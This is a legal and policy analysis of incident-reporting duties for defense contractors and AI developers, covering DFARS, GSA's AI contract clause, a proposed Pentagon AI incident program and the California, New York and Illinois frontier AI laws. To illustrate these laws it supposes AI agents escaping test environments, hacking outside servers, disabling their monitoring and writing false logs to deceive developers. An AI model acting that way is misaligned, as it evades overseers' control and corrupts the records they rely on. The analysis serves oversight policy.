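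On December 3, 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors evaluating compliance programs at companies that develop, deploy or use "Super Intelligence", the administration's term for advanced AI. Prosecutors normally look at a company's program once they suspect a crime, so the guidance gives developers a reason to prepare for an investigation but does not itself oblige them to report an accident.

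Paragraph (c) would add little for many of these vendors, because developers often sell agencies the same models they sell to other customers, and the exemption for commercial services applies to developers of any size. Their internal reporting channels therefore depend mainly on their own policies, although a California law now requires the largest developers to let staff report certain dangers anonymously.

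## Contractors' duty to report cyber incidents

Defense contractors must also tell the Pentagon when someone breaks into their computers, even if nobody at the company has done anything wrong. The duty comes from clause 252.204-7012 of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Pentagon's additions to the FAR. The break-in itself triggers the duty, and contractors have 72 hours to report it.

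### The Pentagon's clause

*Subpart 204.73*, the part of the DFARS on protecting defense information, requires the clause in every Pentagon contract except those solely for off-the-shelf items, which the government buys in the same form as other customers. The clause has no minimum contract value, so it applies to many contracts that are too small to require the 2008 disclosure clause.

A contractor's duty to report begins when it discovers a cyber incident. The clause, *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), defines an incident as "actions taken through the use of computer networks" that compromise a system or its data, or have an actual or potentially adverse effect on them. A compromise includes a breach of security rules in which someone may have seen or copied data without permission, so the contractor must report even without proof that data left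 its network.

The incident must also affect covered defense information, a system that holds it, or support, such as airlift, that the contract designates as critical to military operations. Covered defense information is mostly controlled unclassified information (CUI), which a law, regulation or government policy requires people to protect. Technical data about a weapon is one example.

Suppose Calder, the radar company, keeps repair data for Air Force radars on its own server. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, its staff discover that an intruder has logged in with a stolen password. Calder must work out which computers, files and accounts the intruder may have reached, and must report the break-in by 9 a.m. on Thursday through a Pentagon website called DIBNet. The report goes to the Defense Department's Cyber Crime Center, which shares it with other Pentagon security offices.

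If Calder isolates any malicious software, it sends a copy to the center. It must keep images (exact copies) of the affected systems and its network monitoring records for at least 90 days after the report so that the Pentagon can ask for them. It must also give the Pentagon access to any other information or equipment needed for forensic analysis. A subcontractor that suffers a break-in reports directly to the Pentagon and gives the prime contractor the report's number.

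Calder can file its report before it knows who broke in or whether it had protected the server properly. Under *Subpart 204.73*, a report "shall not, by itself, be interpreted as evidence" that the contractor's security was inadequate. The contracting officer must consult the cybersecurity office of the military department concerned before judging Calder's compliance. But the report counts as information created for the Pentagon, which may use it for any lawful purpose and share it with law enforcement. If the report shows that Calder ignored its security obligations, the government can still act on that.

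The definition does not require the intruder to be human, so Calder would also have to report an AI agent copying the repair data without permission. However, if a developer's AI agent left a test environment and damaged a stranger's computers, the clause would not require the developer to report it unless the incident also affected the developer's own defense data, the systems that hold it or critical support.

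### Late and incomplete reports

The duty has had its present scope since 2015. GAO's *DOD Cybersecurity* (2022) found that the Cyber Crime Center received more than 1,500 mandatory reports between then and the end of 2021, or about 240 a year. Contractors also sent 4,371 voluntary reports of cyber activity that they had no duty to report. The Pentagon's old voluntary program for fraud had attracted far fewer reports. One likely reason is that a company that reports its own false invoices is admitting to a crime, while a hacked company is usually the victim of one.

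Contractors filed many of the mandatory reports late. GAO estimated from a sample that 51 percent came more than four days after discovery, and 20 percent more than 20 days after. It allowed four days instead of three because the records did not show the hour of discovery. In 55 percent of the reports, the contractor did not know whether the attack had succeeded, and in 21 percent it did not know whether the attack had affected defense information. Only 11 percent of the reports included a follow-up. These estimates have a margin of error of up to eight percentage points.

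Officials at the Cyber Crime Center told GAO that it was unrealistic to expect companies to always have the required information within three days. Contractors in two discussion groups thought three days was reasonable for a first report but said they knew little by then. The center's analysts could ask for more information later, but this took a lot of work and some companies did not reply.

Although a cyber incident is an observable event, contractors disagreed about when the reporting deadline started. Some counted "discovery" from the day an internal review confirmed the incident, which delayed their reports by several weeks. The May 2024 text of the clause still does not define the term. The credible evidence standard for fraud allows the same kind of delay.

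Other contractors did not report at all. In 2020, hackers whom the federal government later identified as Russian intelligence put malicious code into updates for SolarWinds network software. According to the Cyber Crime Center, several defense contractors found the code on their systems but did not report it, because they had not seen it run or take any data. The clause covers potentially adverse effects, so a cautious contractor would probably have reported the code. An AI developer could make the same excuse after learning that an agent had gained access to a system it was not supposed to reach but had not used that access.

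The center has no authority to enforce the deadline. Each contract's contracting officer is responsible for that. GAO recommended that the Pentagon encourage fuller and faster reports. It later closed the recommendation because the Pentagon had started briefing contractors and was offering eligible companies free security services. These measures may help companies that want to comply, but they do not make it riskier to report late.

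GAO's percentages cover only the reports contractors filed. Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026) puts the number of defense contractors and subcontractors subject to the clause at 72,000, which would mean about one mandatory report a year for every 300 companies. That seems low for an industry that foreign hackers target, but many of these companies may have had no reportable incidents.

### The proposed government-wide clause

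Many civilian agency contractors have had no comparable cybersecurity requirements, according to Mayer Brown's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Safeguarding and Incident-Reporting Framework* (2026). In October 2023, the agencies that maintain the FAR proposed a government-wide reporting clause (FAR case 2021-017) to carry out an executive order that President Biden had signed in May 2021 (DoD, GSA and NASA, 2023).

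The proposal was stricter than the Pentagon's clause. A contractor would have to report an incident within eight hours and send updates every 72 hours, according to Morgan Lewis' *Cybersecurity Rules, GSA Fraud Referrals, and the Army's Janus Program* (2026). It would also have to preserve affected systems, cooperate with investigators and provide software bills of materials, which list the components of a program. Bidders would have to state that their earlier incident reports were current, accurate and complete. A company that had left out an incident would risk making a false statement to the government. Morrison Foerster's *The FAR Council's Proposed Cybersecurity Overhaul* (2023) warned that a violation could lead to liability under the False Claims Act.

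The clause would apply to contracts that include information and communications technology, even some for off-the-shelf products. The FAR Council estimated that about 75 percent of contractors have such contracts, according to *FAR Council Proposes Pair of Major Cybersecurity Rules for Government Contracts*, an alert by Wiley Rein. The clause would almost certainly cover contracts for AI models.

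Two industry groups, the Cybersecurity Coalition and the Alliance for Digital Innovation, urged the government to treat contractors differently from federal agencies, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Cybersecurity Coalition, ADI Submit Comments on Updated Acquisition Regulations*. The January 2025 version of a separate FAR proposal, on incidents involving CUI, also set an eight-hour deadline, which applied even to suspected incidents. In June 2026 the FAR Council extended the deadline to 72 hours, to match the Pentagon's clause and allow more accurate first reports, and removed the requirement to report suspected incidents.

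Industry still objected. Starks (2026) reports in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish* that the Aerospace Industries Association asked for 30 calendar days. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted a single place to report and complained that contractors would still have to notify separate agencies. Mayer Brown, however, expects that under the proposal civilian contractors would use one website run by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

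GAO's findings support moving away from an eight-hour deadline, since contractors often knew little even after three days. They do not support a 30-day deadline, because contractors themselves thought three days was reasonable for a first report, and waiting a month would leave other companies without a warning while the same hackers were still active. The findings also suggest that the compulsory updates in the 2023 proposal would be useful, because few contractors had followed up under the Pentagon's clause. The CUI proposal is weaker on updates because it requires a supplement only if the investigation finds important gaps in the first report.

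The 2023 proposal has moved slowly. According to *FAR Council lines up December release of first two rulemakings* (Friedman, 2024), the agencies aimed to publish the final rule in December 2024. By September 2026, the target had moved to that month, but Morgan Lewis called the date an estimate and noted that the final text had not appeared. The final rule could differ from the proposal, particularly on the reporting deadline, given that the FAR Council changed its mind about CUI.

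CISA is preparing a broader rule under a 2022 law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours, whether or not they have federal contracts. That rule was still under White House review on November 11, 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House* (2026). GSA used the same 72-hour deadline in a June 2026 draft clause for AI purchases.

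### False claims about cybersecurity

The Pentagon's clause also requires contractors to protect their systems according to a federal standard, NIST SP 800-171, which has 110 security requirements. Recent False Claims Act cases have mostly concerned this duty rather than late incident reports. Contractors score themselves against the standard, and contracting officers check that a current score is in a Pentagon database before they award a contract. Scores range from -203 to 110, the score for meeting every requirement. If a company knowingly posts a false score, or bills the Pentagon knowing that it lacks the required protections, the Justice Department may treat its invoices as false claims.

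LOGZONE, a contractor in Alabama, rated its own cybersecurity a perfect 110 in October 2021. Government assessors gave it -170 in February 2024. In June 2026 it agreed to pay $507,144 to settle claims involving two Navy contracts, according to the Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144 to Resolve False Claims Act*. MORSECORP, in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104, but an outside consultant later put the true figure at -142. It settled for $4.6 million in March 2025, according to Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement Reinforces Cybersecurity as a False Claims Act* (2026).

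Honeywell Aerospace agreed in September 2026 to pay about $2.04 million to settle Justice Department allegations that a Honeywell unit had billed for more than three years while one of its networks fell short of the standard. The department did not allege a data breach. Rachel Tenney, a former employee who had filed a whistleblower suit, will receive about $376,000. Honeywell's payment was about 2.1 times the $972,628 that the Justice Department's *Honeywell Settlement Agreement* (2026) classes as restitution. The LOGZONE and Honeywell settlements resolved allegations without a finding of liability.

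In fiscal 2025 the Justice Department recovered more than $52 million in nine cybersecurity settlements, less than 1 percent of its $6.8 billion in False Claims Act recoveries. Whistleblowers started the Honeywell and MORSECORP cases, and the government's own assessment led to the LOGZONE case. Independent checks might expose more false scores. The Pentagon had planned to start requiring outside certification on November 10, 2026, for contracts involving sensitive information, but it suspended the plan in July, citing high costs and a shortage of assessors, so it still depends largely on contractors to score themselves honestly.

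Because the 2008 rule covers violations of the False Claims Act, a contractor may have to disclose its own false security score. Suppose the investigation of Calder's break-in shows that the server never had a protection Calder had counted toward its score. If the person who prepared the score made an honest mistake, there is no violation. If he knew the score was false, or made it up without checking, and Calder then billed under the contract, Calder probably has credible evidence of a violation.

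The contractor would then have to write to the Pentagon's inspector general, whether or not the intruder took anything. Its earlier report through DIBNet would not be enough.

Disclosure can also reduce the cost of a settlement. Aero Turbine, the California contractor that reported its own security failures, paid about 1.5 times the government's loss instead of the usual double, according to Shumaker. On a $1.75 million settlement, that implies a saving of about $580,000. Under the 2008 rule, disclosure is mandatory once a company has credible evidence of a violation, although Shumaker calls Aero Turbine's disclosures voluntary and presents self-disclosure as an option for companies to evaluate.

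### Event-based and violation-based duties

Under the cyber clause, a company reports to the government early, often with little detail, and can do so without accusing its own staff. The report goes to specialists in computer crime, but the contracting officers who enforce the deadline may know little about network security. The 2008 rule allows more time for a full account and has a clearer penalty.

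| | Cyber clause (DFARS 252.204-7012) | 2008 mandatory disclosure rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A cyber incident that affects defense information, a system that holds it, or critical support | Credible evidence of a listed crime or a False Claims Act violation; for debarment, also a significant overpayment |
| Clock | 72 hours from discovery | "Timely", with no fixed number of days |
| Recipient | The Pentagon's Cyber Crime Center, through DIBNet | The agency's OIG, with a copy to the contracting officer |
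| Fault | Not necessary; a report alone is not evidence of poor security | Someone must appear to have broken a listed law, except for overpayments |
| Sanction | No specific penalty in the clause; the contracting officer enforces it, and false statements about security can lead to False Claims Act liability | Suspension or debarment if a principal knowingly fails to disclose |

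## Two 2026 proposals for reporting by federal AI vendors

In 2026 federal officials and lawmakers began writing reporting duties specifically for AI products. In March GSA published a draft contract clause with the same 72-hour deadline as the Pentagon's cyber clause. GSA's clause took effect in October, after two rounds of comments had narrowed it considerably. In May a House subcommittee proposed a Pentagon program to collect reports of AI incidents and weaknesses, and in June the House Armed Services Committee approved a defense bill that included it.

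### GSA's March draft

GSA first circulated a draft of the clause, numbered 552.239-7001, in January, according to Holland & Knight's *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules For LLM Contractors* (2026). It published a new draft on March 6 and planned to add the clause to its supply schedules that spring. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) told contracting officers to put the clause in all contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities", a phrase it did not define. It set no minimum contract value, so the clause could have applied to the one-dollar government-wide deals, which fall far below the 2008 disclosure clause's threshold. Mondaq's *AI For GSA Contractors* (2026) warned that some of the wording might also cover companies that only used AI while doing other government work.

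The draft would have required vendors to report any confirmed or suspected incident as soon as possible, and no later than 72 hours after discovering it. It took its definition of an incident from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, the law on the security of federal agencies' computer systems. That definition covers any occurrence that endangers, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system. It also covers violations, and imminent threats of violation, of law, security policies or acceptable use policies.

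The draft would have required the vendor to file the report with CISA and notify the contracting officer and any other contact the government had named. The vendor would have had to describe, as far as it knew, the incident, the data affected, the steps it had taken, the time needed for a full repair and how it would prevent a recurrence. It would then have had to update all of these recipients daily until it resolved the incident. Compulsory updates make sense because contractors rarely followed up under the Pentagon's clause, but daily ones would become a formality in an investigation that lasts for months. The draft gave inspectors general no role.

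This part of the draft did not limit the duty to government data, or even to the product an agency had bought. If a developer's AI agent had escaped from a test environment and broken into a stranger's servers, the developer would, on a literal reading, have had to report it, because the agent would have endangered an information system without lawful authority. A developer that failed to protect its model's weights as it had promised in its safety framework would arguably have had to report that too, as a violation of a security policy, but skipping a promised test for dangerous capabilities probably would not have qualified. GSA may not have intended any of this, because most of the clause concerns the protection of government data, and a vendor could have argued that the definition came from a law about the government's own systems.

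The draft made the contractor responsible for its "Service Providers", meaning any company that provided, operated or licensed the AI system without being a party to the contract. For example, a software company might sell an agency a search tool built on another developer's model. If an intruder broke into the developer's servers, the developer might know within hours, while the software company might find out only if the developer told it. The draft allowed either company to file the report but did not specify whose discovery started the 72-hour reporting period. If neither reported on time, the software company would have been answerable to the government because it had signed the contract.

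### Notice of weaker safeguards

Another paragraph of the March draft was more closely related to safety frameworks. It required the contractor to notify the government within seven calendar days of identifying a change to the AI service that materially weakened its safety guardrails or behavioral constraints in certain ways. The notice had to explain the purpose of the change, how the company had evaluated it and any new limitations or risks. For example, if a developer loosened the filter that stopped its model from writing malicious software, an agency using the model would probably have been entitled to an explanation.

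This duty arises from a change in the service. If the filter had never worked and a later test revealed this, the service would not have changed, and the developer could reasonably have concluded that it owed no notice. A developer that released a new model without a promised test might not have weakened any guardrail either.

The same draft barred AI systems from refusing government requests because of the contractor's or developer's "discretionary policies", but it did not require anyone to retrain a model. A safety framework is such a policy, and refusing dangerous requests is a common safeguard. A vendor might therefore have had to report weakening a safeguard that the contract forbade it to apply to the government. This conflict resembled the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on how the military could use Anthropic's models.

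The penalties in GSA's draft were mainly for problems with the AI system, not for failures to report. The government could suspend use of the system until the vendor had dealt with performance problems. If an agency ended the contract because the vendor had violated the clause's "Unbiased AI Principles", which required the system to be truthful and politically neutral, the vendor had to pay the reasonable cost of removing the system. The draft set no comparable payment for a late or missing incident report, which would have been an ordinary breach of contract.

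### Comments and revisions

Industry asked for more time, and GSA took the clause out of the spring update to its schedules, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*. The comment deadline moved from March 20 to April 3. *GSA's Proposed AI Clause* (Letson, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) described the clause's obligations as substantial and wide-ranging.

Several commenters agreed with the clause's aim but objected to its methods. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Industry Response to Proposed GSAR Clause 552.239-7001* (2026) praised GSA's efforts to set safeguards, and FAI's *GSA and the Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a think tank's comment, agreed that the agency was right to seek secure procurement. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), whose members sell commercial products to agencies, listed incident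 reporting among its members' concerns. It argued that excessive requirements could drive companies out of the government market and leave the government "less, not more, secure". The coalition's members would bear the cost of the clause, so they had reason to emphasize this risk. Civil-society groups also filed comments, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *GSAR 552.239-7001, Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

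On June 17 GSA published a second draft, which covered only large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots and most agents. GSA requested comments by August 3 in its Federal Register notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). The draft narrowed the government's license to a model's commercially available features and functions, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). That change should have eased the conflict with developers' usage limits, since a model's ordinary refusals are arguably among its functions.

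Venable also describes a new duty to notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of any known failure to follow the clause. Like the 2008 rule, this duty requires contractors to report their own breaches, but it sets a fixed deadline and the report goes to the contracting officer.

The June draft covered suppliers in four additional clauses, one each for developers, operators, integrators and service providers. PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower license but called the duties on developers of open-weight models unworkable. These developers publish the weights for others to download, so they may not know that a government contractor is using their model, let alone have a contract with that contractor. PSC also asked GSA to phase in the requirements.

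Nvidia's chief of external affairs, Bruce Andrews, wrote to GSA that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". GSA largely adopted this position, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The final version, issued on September 28, passes the duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data.

Nvidia's principle is sensible for protecting data, but it leaves a gap in safety reporting. A cloud company can run a developer's model on its own servers without the developer ever handling the agency's data. The developer still knows the most about how the model behaves and what went wrong in testing, yet the final clause may place no reporting duty on it. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) says the contractor remains responsible even when it does not control the model, and advises contractors to write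 information-sharing duties into their agreements with suppliers. A small reseller may have trouble getting a large developer to agree to such terms.

The table shows how the clause changed.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | GSA contracts for AI capabilities | GSA contracts in which an LLM processes government data, with exceptions for common commercial products and incidental use | GSA purchases in which an LLM is a material feature and directly receives or produces government data |
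| Incidents to report | Any confirmed or suspected incident under the 2014 security law | Any incident affecting a contractor or third party that handles government data | Incidents affecting an LLM used in the contract that may affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data |
| Deadline for incidents | 72 hours, then daily updates | 72 hours, then daily updates | 72 hours, then daily updates |
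| Notice of the vendor's own violations | None | Any known violation of the clause, within 72 hours | A material violation, within 72 hours of actual knowledge |
| Suppliers | The contractor answers for every service provider | Separate clauses for four types of supplier | Duties pass to subcontractors that do AI work and handle government data |
| Consequences | Suspension of use until the vendor fixes performance problems; decommissioning costs after termination over the neutrality principles | Similar, but with a cap on costs, and notice and a chance to correct the problem before termination for cause | Suspension of use at any time; decommissioning costs capped at 25 percent of the affected order |

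### The final clause

GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, so it can apply before the formal rulemaking that GSA says will follow. It took effect on October 19 for new GSA solicitations, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts (MeriTalk, *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*). GSA planned to include it in a schedule update on November 6 (Wiley Rein, 2026, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*). Some earlier commenters were relieved by the changes but still worried about how the clause would work in practice (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*).

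The clause does not cover awards that the Pentagon makes directly, such as its other transaction agreement with OpenAI. Where it applies, it takes precedence over the vendor's commercial terms, so a developer cannot use its standard terms of service to avoid the reporting duty.

GSA also reduced duplicate reporting. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), a vendor may satisfy the clause with reports to CISA or incident reports under FedRAMP, the government's program for approving the security of cloud services. The reports must contain substantially the same information, and the contracting officer must receive them at the same time.

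The revised trigger makes this essentially a data security clause. If an intruder copies an agency's prompts from a vendor's servers, the vendor must report it. The vendor must also report if its AI agent deletes the agency's records, because that affects their integrity and availability. But if the model gives an agency employee working instructions for a cyberattack, the agency's own data may be safe and the clause may not apply. The clause therefore covers only some AI safety incidents, even within the government's use of a product.

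The clause mostly does not cover the developer's own testing. An agent that escapes from a laboratory and breaks into another company's computers would trigger it only if the incident affected a model used under the contract and put government data at risk. An escape by an unreleased model would normally do neither. If the agency uses the same model that escaped, the escape is a warning about the agency's system, but the developer could still argue that government data was never at risk.

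Vendors must still give notice of weaker safeguards, and the seven-day deadline now applies to a "material change that materially increases" bias, weakens guardrails or makes the model less accurate. A developer that drops a safeguard from a model an agency is using may have to report it, whether or not its framework permits the change. A company that releases a model without a test its framework requires has broken its framework but has not necessarily changed a service that an agency uses. GSA's clause also does not require vendors to comply with their frameworks, so the breach is not in itself a violation that the vendor must report.

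An agency can look for some problems itself. The clause reserves the government's right to run automated tests of the model for safety, bias and other qualities. It also requires vendors to provide a record of the steps an AI agent takes, which could help an agency discover that the AI had exceeded its instructions. These tests and records help with the product the agency is using, but they do not show what the developer has seen in unreleased models.

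The duty to report a material violation is the part of the clause closest to the 2008 rule. The clause requires "actual knowledge", a more demanding trigger than credible evidence, so a company that suspects a violation but has not confirmed it can wait. Once it knows, it has 72 hours to report, a much clearer deadline than the 2008 rule's "timely". The report goes to the contracting officer, who may have little experience of judging misconduct. As with a false security score, a vendor that knowingly billed the agency despite the violation might also have to write to the inspector general under the 2008 rule.

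The clause's sanctions are weak. An agency that depends on a model may be reluctant to suspend it, and the 25 percent cap would limit the decommissioning costs charged to the vendor on a one-dollar order to 25 cents. Neither sanction specifically targets concealment, unlike the threat of debarment under the 2008 rule.

### The proposed Pentagon program

The House proposal covers a wider range of AI failures. It is section 1501 of the subcommittee's text in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. It would require the secretary of defense to set up a single program for reporting, tracking, analyzing and correcting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department. An official chosen by the secretary would receive the reports, look for trends and issue alerts.

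A "covered AI incident" would be an event in which an AI system does any of the following:

- It causes unintended operational, safety or security harm.
- It operates outside approved safety, legal or mission guardrails.
- It materially degrades a mission's performance or reliability, either in real use or in realistic conditions.
- It behaves in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant unintended harm of the same kinds.

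The fourth category covers near misses, so a drone selecting the wrong target would be reportable even if its operator stopped it in time. The second category does not require harm or the risk of harm. If an agent connected to an outside network that the Pentagon had barred it from using, the connection would be an incident.

A "covered AI vulnerability" would be an exploitable weakness or systemic issue in an AI system or a related component that could materially affect a mission, compromise the system's integrity, create a safety risk or lead to unauthorized or unintended behavior. It would qualify even if nobody had exploited it and it had not caused an incident.

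The official would sort the reports by whether they needed a department-wide, program-level or local response. For the most serious group, the department would have to write a corrective plan and verify that any mitigations were in place before operational use continued. The Pentagon would have to show that it had acted on a report, which the 2008 rule does not require of an inspector general.

The bill does not define "harm", and it applies the word "significant" only to near misses. Under a literal reading, an AI scheduling tool that sent a repair crew to the wrong hangar for an hour would have caused operational harm and thus a reportable incident, but a tool that almost did so would not, because the possible harm was insignificant. Pentagon staff would need a threshold to avoid many trivial reports. The secretary could set one in instructions, but the bill does not require it. Wiley Rein's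 *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) calls the program the first of its kind and notes that the proposal provides for protected disclosures, "though other details remain vague".

### Mandatory and protected reports

The secretary would have to "require prompt reporting" of both incidents and vulnerabilities, but the bill does not specify who must report or set a deadline in hours. The secretary could require reports only from military units and program offices, or also from vendors through their contracts. Section 1501 contains no penalty for failing to report. Unless the department added a reporting clause to its contracts, a vendor might therefore be free not to report an incident.

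The bill is clearer about who may report. Members of the armed forces, civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors at any tier could use a protected disclosure process if they reported in good faith. The Pentagon could not retaliate against them, including through adverse contract or personnel actions, solely because they reported. It would also need procedures to protect sensitive, proprietary and classified information in the reports.

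The protection covers only the report, so a company that disclosed a defect could still lose a contract because of the defect. The protection also applies only to retaliation by the department. If an engineer at an AI developer reported a dangerous flaw against her managers' wishes, section 1501 would not stop the company from dismissing her. She would have to rely on the existing whistleblower protections for contractors' employees.

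The program would emphasize non-punitive reporting and borrow practices from established systems for reporting accidents and software flaws. That approach suits an accident in which nobody has broken a law, because the Pentagon mostly needs to know what happened and whether the same model might fail elsewhere. It is less useful when a vendor expects to lose sales if the Pentagon learns of a flaw, because a promise not to punish the vendor for reporting does little to offset that loss.

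It is unclear whether the program covers a developer's own testing. It applies to development and testing as well as operation, but the text refers to AI systems "within the Department of Defense". The program clearly covers a failure during the Pentagon's own trials, but probably not one during a developer's internal test of a model that the Pentagon has never used, even if the model escapes and does serious damage.

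Many cases would fall between these two. Suppose a developer's testers find that an AI agent Pentagon staff already use can turn off its monitoring software. The flaw could lead to unauthorized behavior in a system the Pentagon uses, so it fits the definition of a vulnerability even though the developer found it in its own laboratory. The developer could report it under the protected process, but whether it had to would depend on the secretary's rules.

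The same logic covers some framework breaches, but only indirectly. If a company released a model to the Pentagon without testing its cyberattack skills, the missing test would be neither an event in which an AI system did something nor a weakness in the system, although it might leave a weakness undiscovered. If the company later ran the test and found a dangerous flaw, it could report the flaw without mentioning that it should have tested earlier. The program would therefore be much better at collecting information about faulty systems than about breaches of companies' safety frameworks.

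This limitation matters more because Section 1512 of the same text would create a framework intended to let the Pentagon deploy new AI models on its main platforms within 30 days of their public release. The framework would include security testing, but a month leaves little time to find problems that the developer already knows about.

The Pentagon would report to the congressional defense committees each year from 2027 to 2031 on the number of incidents and vulnerabilities, the main trends and the corrective action taken. As with contractors' fraud disclosures, a rise in the number might mean more failures or more candor, but the descriptions of recurring problems would be more useful to Congress.

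### Progress in Congress

The subcommittee's text came out on May 27, and the full House Armed Services Committee approved the defense bill in June by 44 votes to 12 (Breaking Defense, 2026). All 12 opponents were Democrats. MeriTalk lists the AI reporting program among the technology provisions in the approved bill. The committee reported the bill, H. R. 8800, to the full House on June 15 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

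The Senate Armed Services Committee reported its own defense bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4784* (2026), on the same day. The two chambers must agree on a single text before the president can sign it, and either could drop or rewrite the Pentagon program before then. The program's status after June is unconfirmed.

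## Laws that require AI developers to report incidents

Three American states and the European Union have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced AI models to report serious incidents, whether or not they sell to a government. The duty falls on the company that trained the model, so it covers developers that GSA's purchasing clause leaves out because they never handle an agency's data. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and the reporting duties in New York and Illinois begin on January 1, 2027.

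### What counts as an incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers "frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but only the large ones must publish a safety framework.

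The law calls a reportable event a critical safety incident and lists four kinds:

- Someone accesses, changes or copies a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

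A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision.

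The list is narrow because most items on it require actual harm. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would probably not have to report the theft. It would probably also not have to report an agent that left its test environment and broke into another company's servers, unless the agent deceived the developer while doing so or the damage counted as harm from a catastrophic risk.

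It is unclear how much damage that would take. A strict reading requires harm as large as the definition describes, which the state would usually learn about from the news. A looser reading would include a cyberattack that could have caused more than $1 billion in damage but that engineers stopped after it had caused $30 million.

Deception is the only kind of incident that can be reportable without causing harm. If an agent doing routine programming inside the developer's network switched off a monitoring tool and wrote false log entries to hide it, the incident might be reportable. The same behavior would not be reportable in a test designed to elicit it, so developers do not have to report every test that succeeds in eliciting deception. Deception during a test of hacking skill could still count, because that test is not designed to provoke it. The developer must also judge whether the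 behavior showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

New York's definitions are almost word for word the same as California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, bringing the Act into line with California's law. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the new text.

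Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, a newsletter on state legislation, describes the definitions, requirements and enforcement in the three laws as nearly identical.

### Deadlines, recipients and confidentiality

In California, a developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The ordinary report gives only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. The developer can amend the report later but does not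 have to, so follow-ups may be as rare as under the Pentagon's cyber clause.

New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they determine that one has occurred or learn facts sufficient for "a reasonable belief" that one has. Illinois also has a 72-hour deadline and a reasonable belief standard, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The FAR councils dropped similar wording from the 2008 rule after contractors complained that it was vague. For AI incidents, the reasonable belief standard has an advantage, because a company can't postpone the deadline by taking longer to confirm what happened.

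Suppose monitoring staff find the false log entries on a Monday, and an internal review confirms three weeks later that the agent deceived the company. A California developer could argue that it discovered the incident only when the review ended, so its report would be due 36 days after that Monday. In New York, the staff's findings might already support a reasonable belief, and the report would then be due that same Thursday. Most large developers operate in all three states, so they will probably follow the 72-hour deadline.

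The reports go to agencies with little history of evaluating AI systems. California's Office of Emergency Services receives them through its cybersecurity center. In Illinois, they go to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. New York is setting up an office to receive them inside its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the department may consider further reporting requirements by rule. It may therefore be able to add near misses without a new statute.

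California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws. Officials in both states may pass the reports to other agencies, and California officials may also send them to the legislature and the federal government. Neither state gives an inspector general a role, but a federal agency that uses a developer's model could learn of an incident if state officials chose to share the report.

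Developers may also be able to meet their state reporting duties by complying with a federal requirement. California may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its incident reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's and it is intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. A developer that chooses this route and then violates the federal requirement also violates California law. New York has a similar provision, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Illinois must designate any federal rules that qualify. GSA's clause probably would not qualify because it protects government data, but a federal purchasing clause written to address catastrophic risk might.

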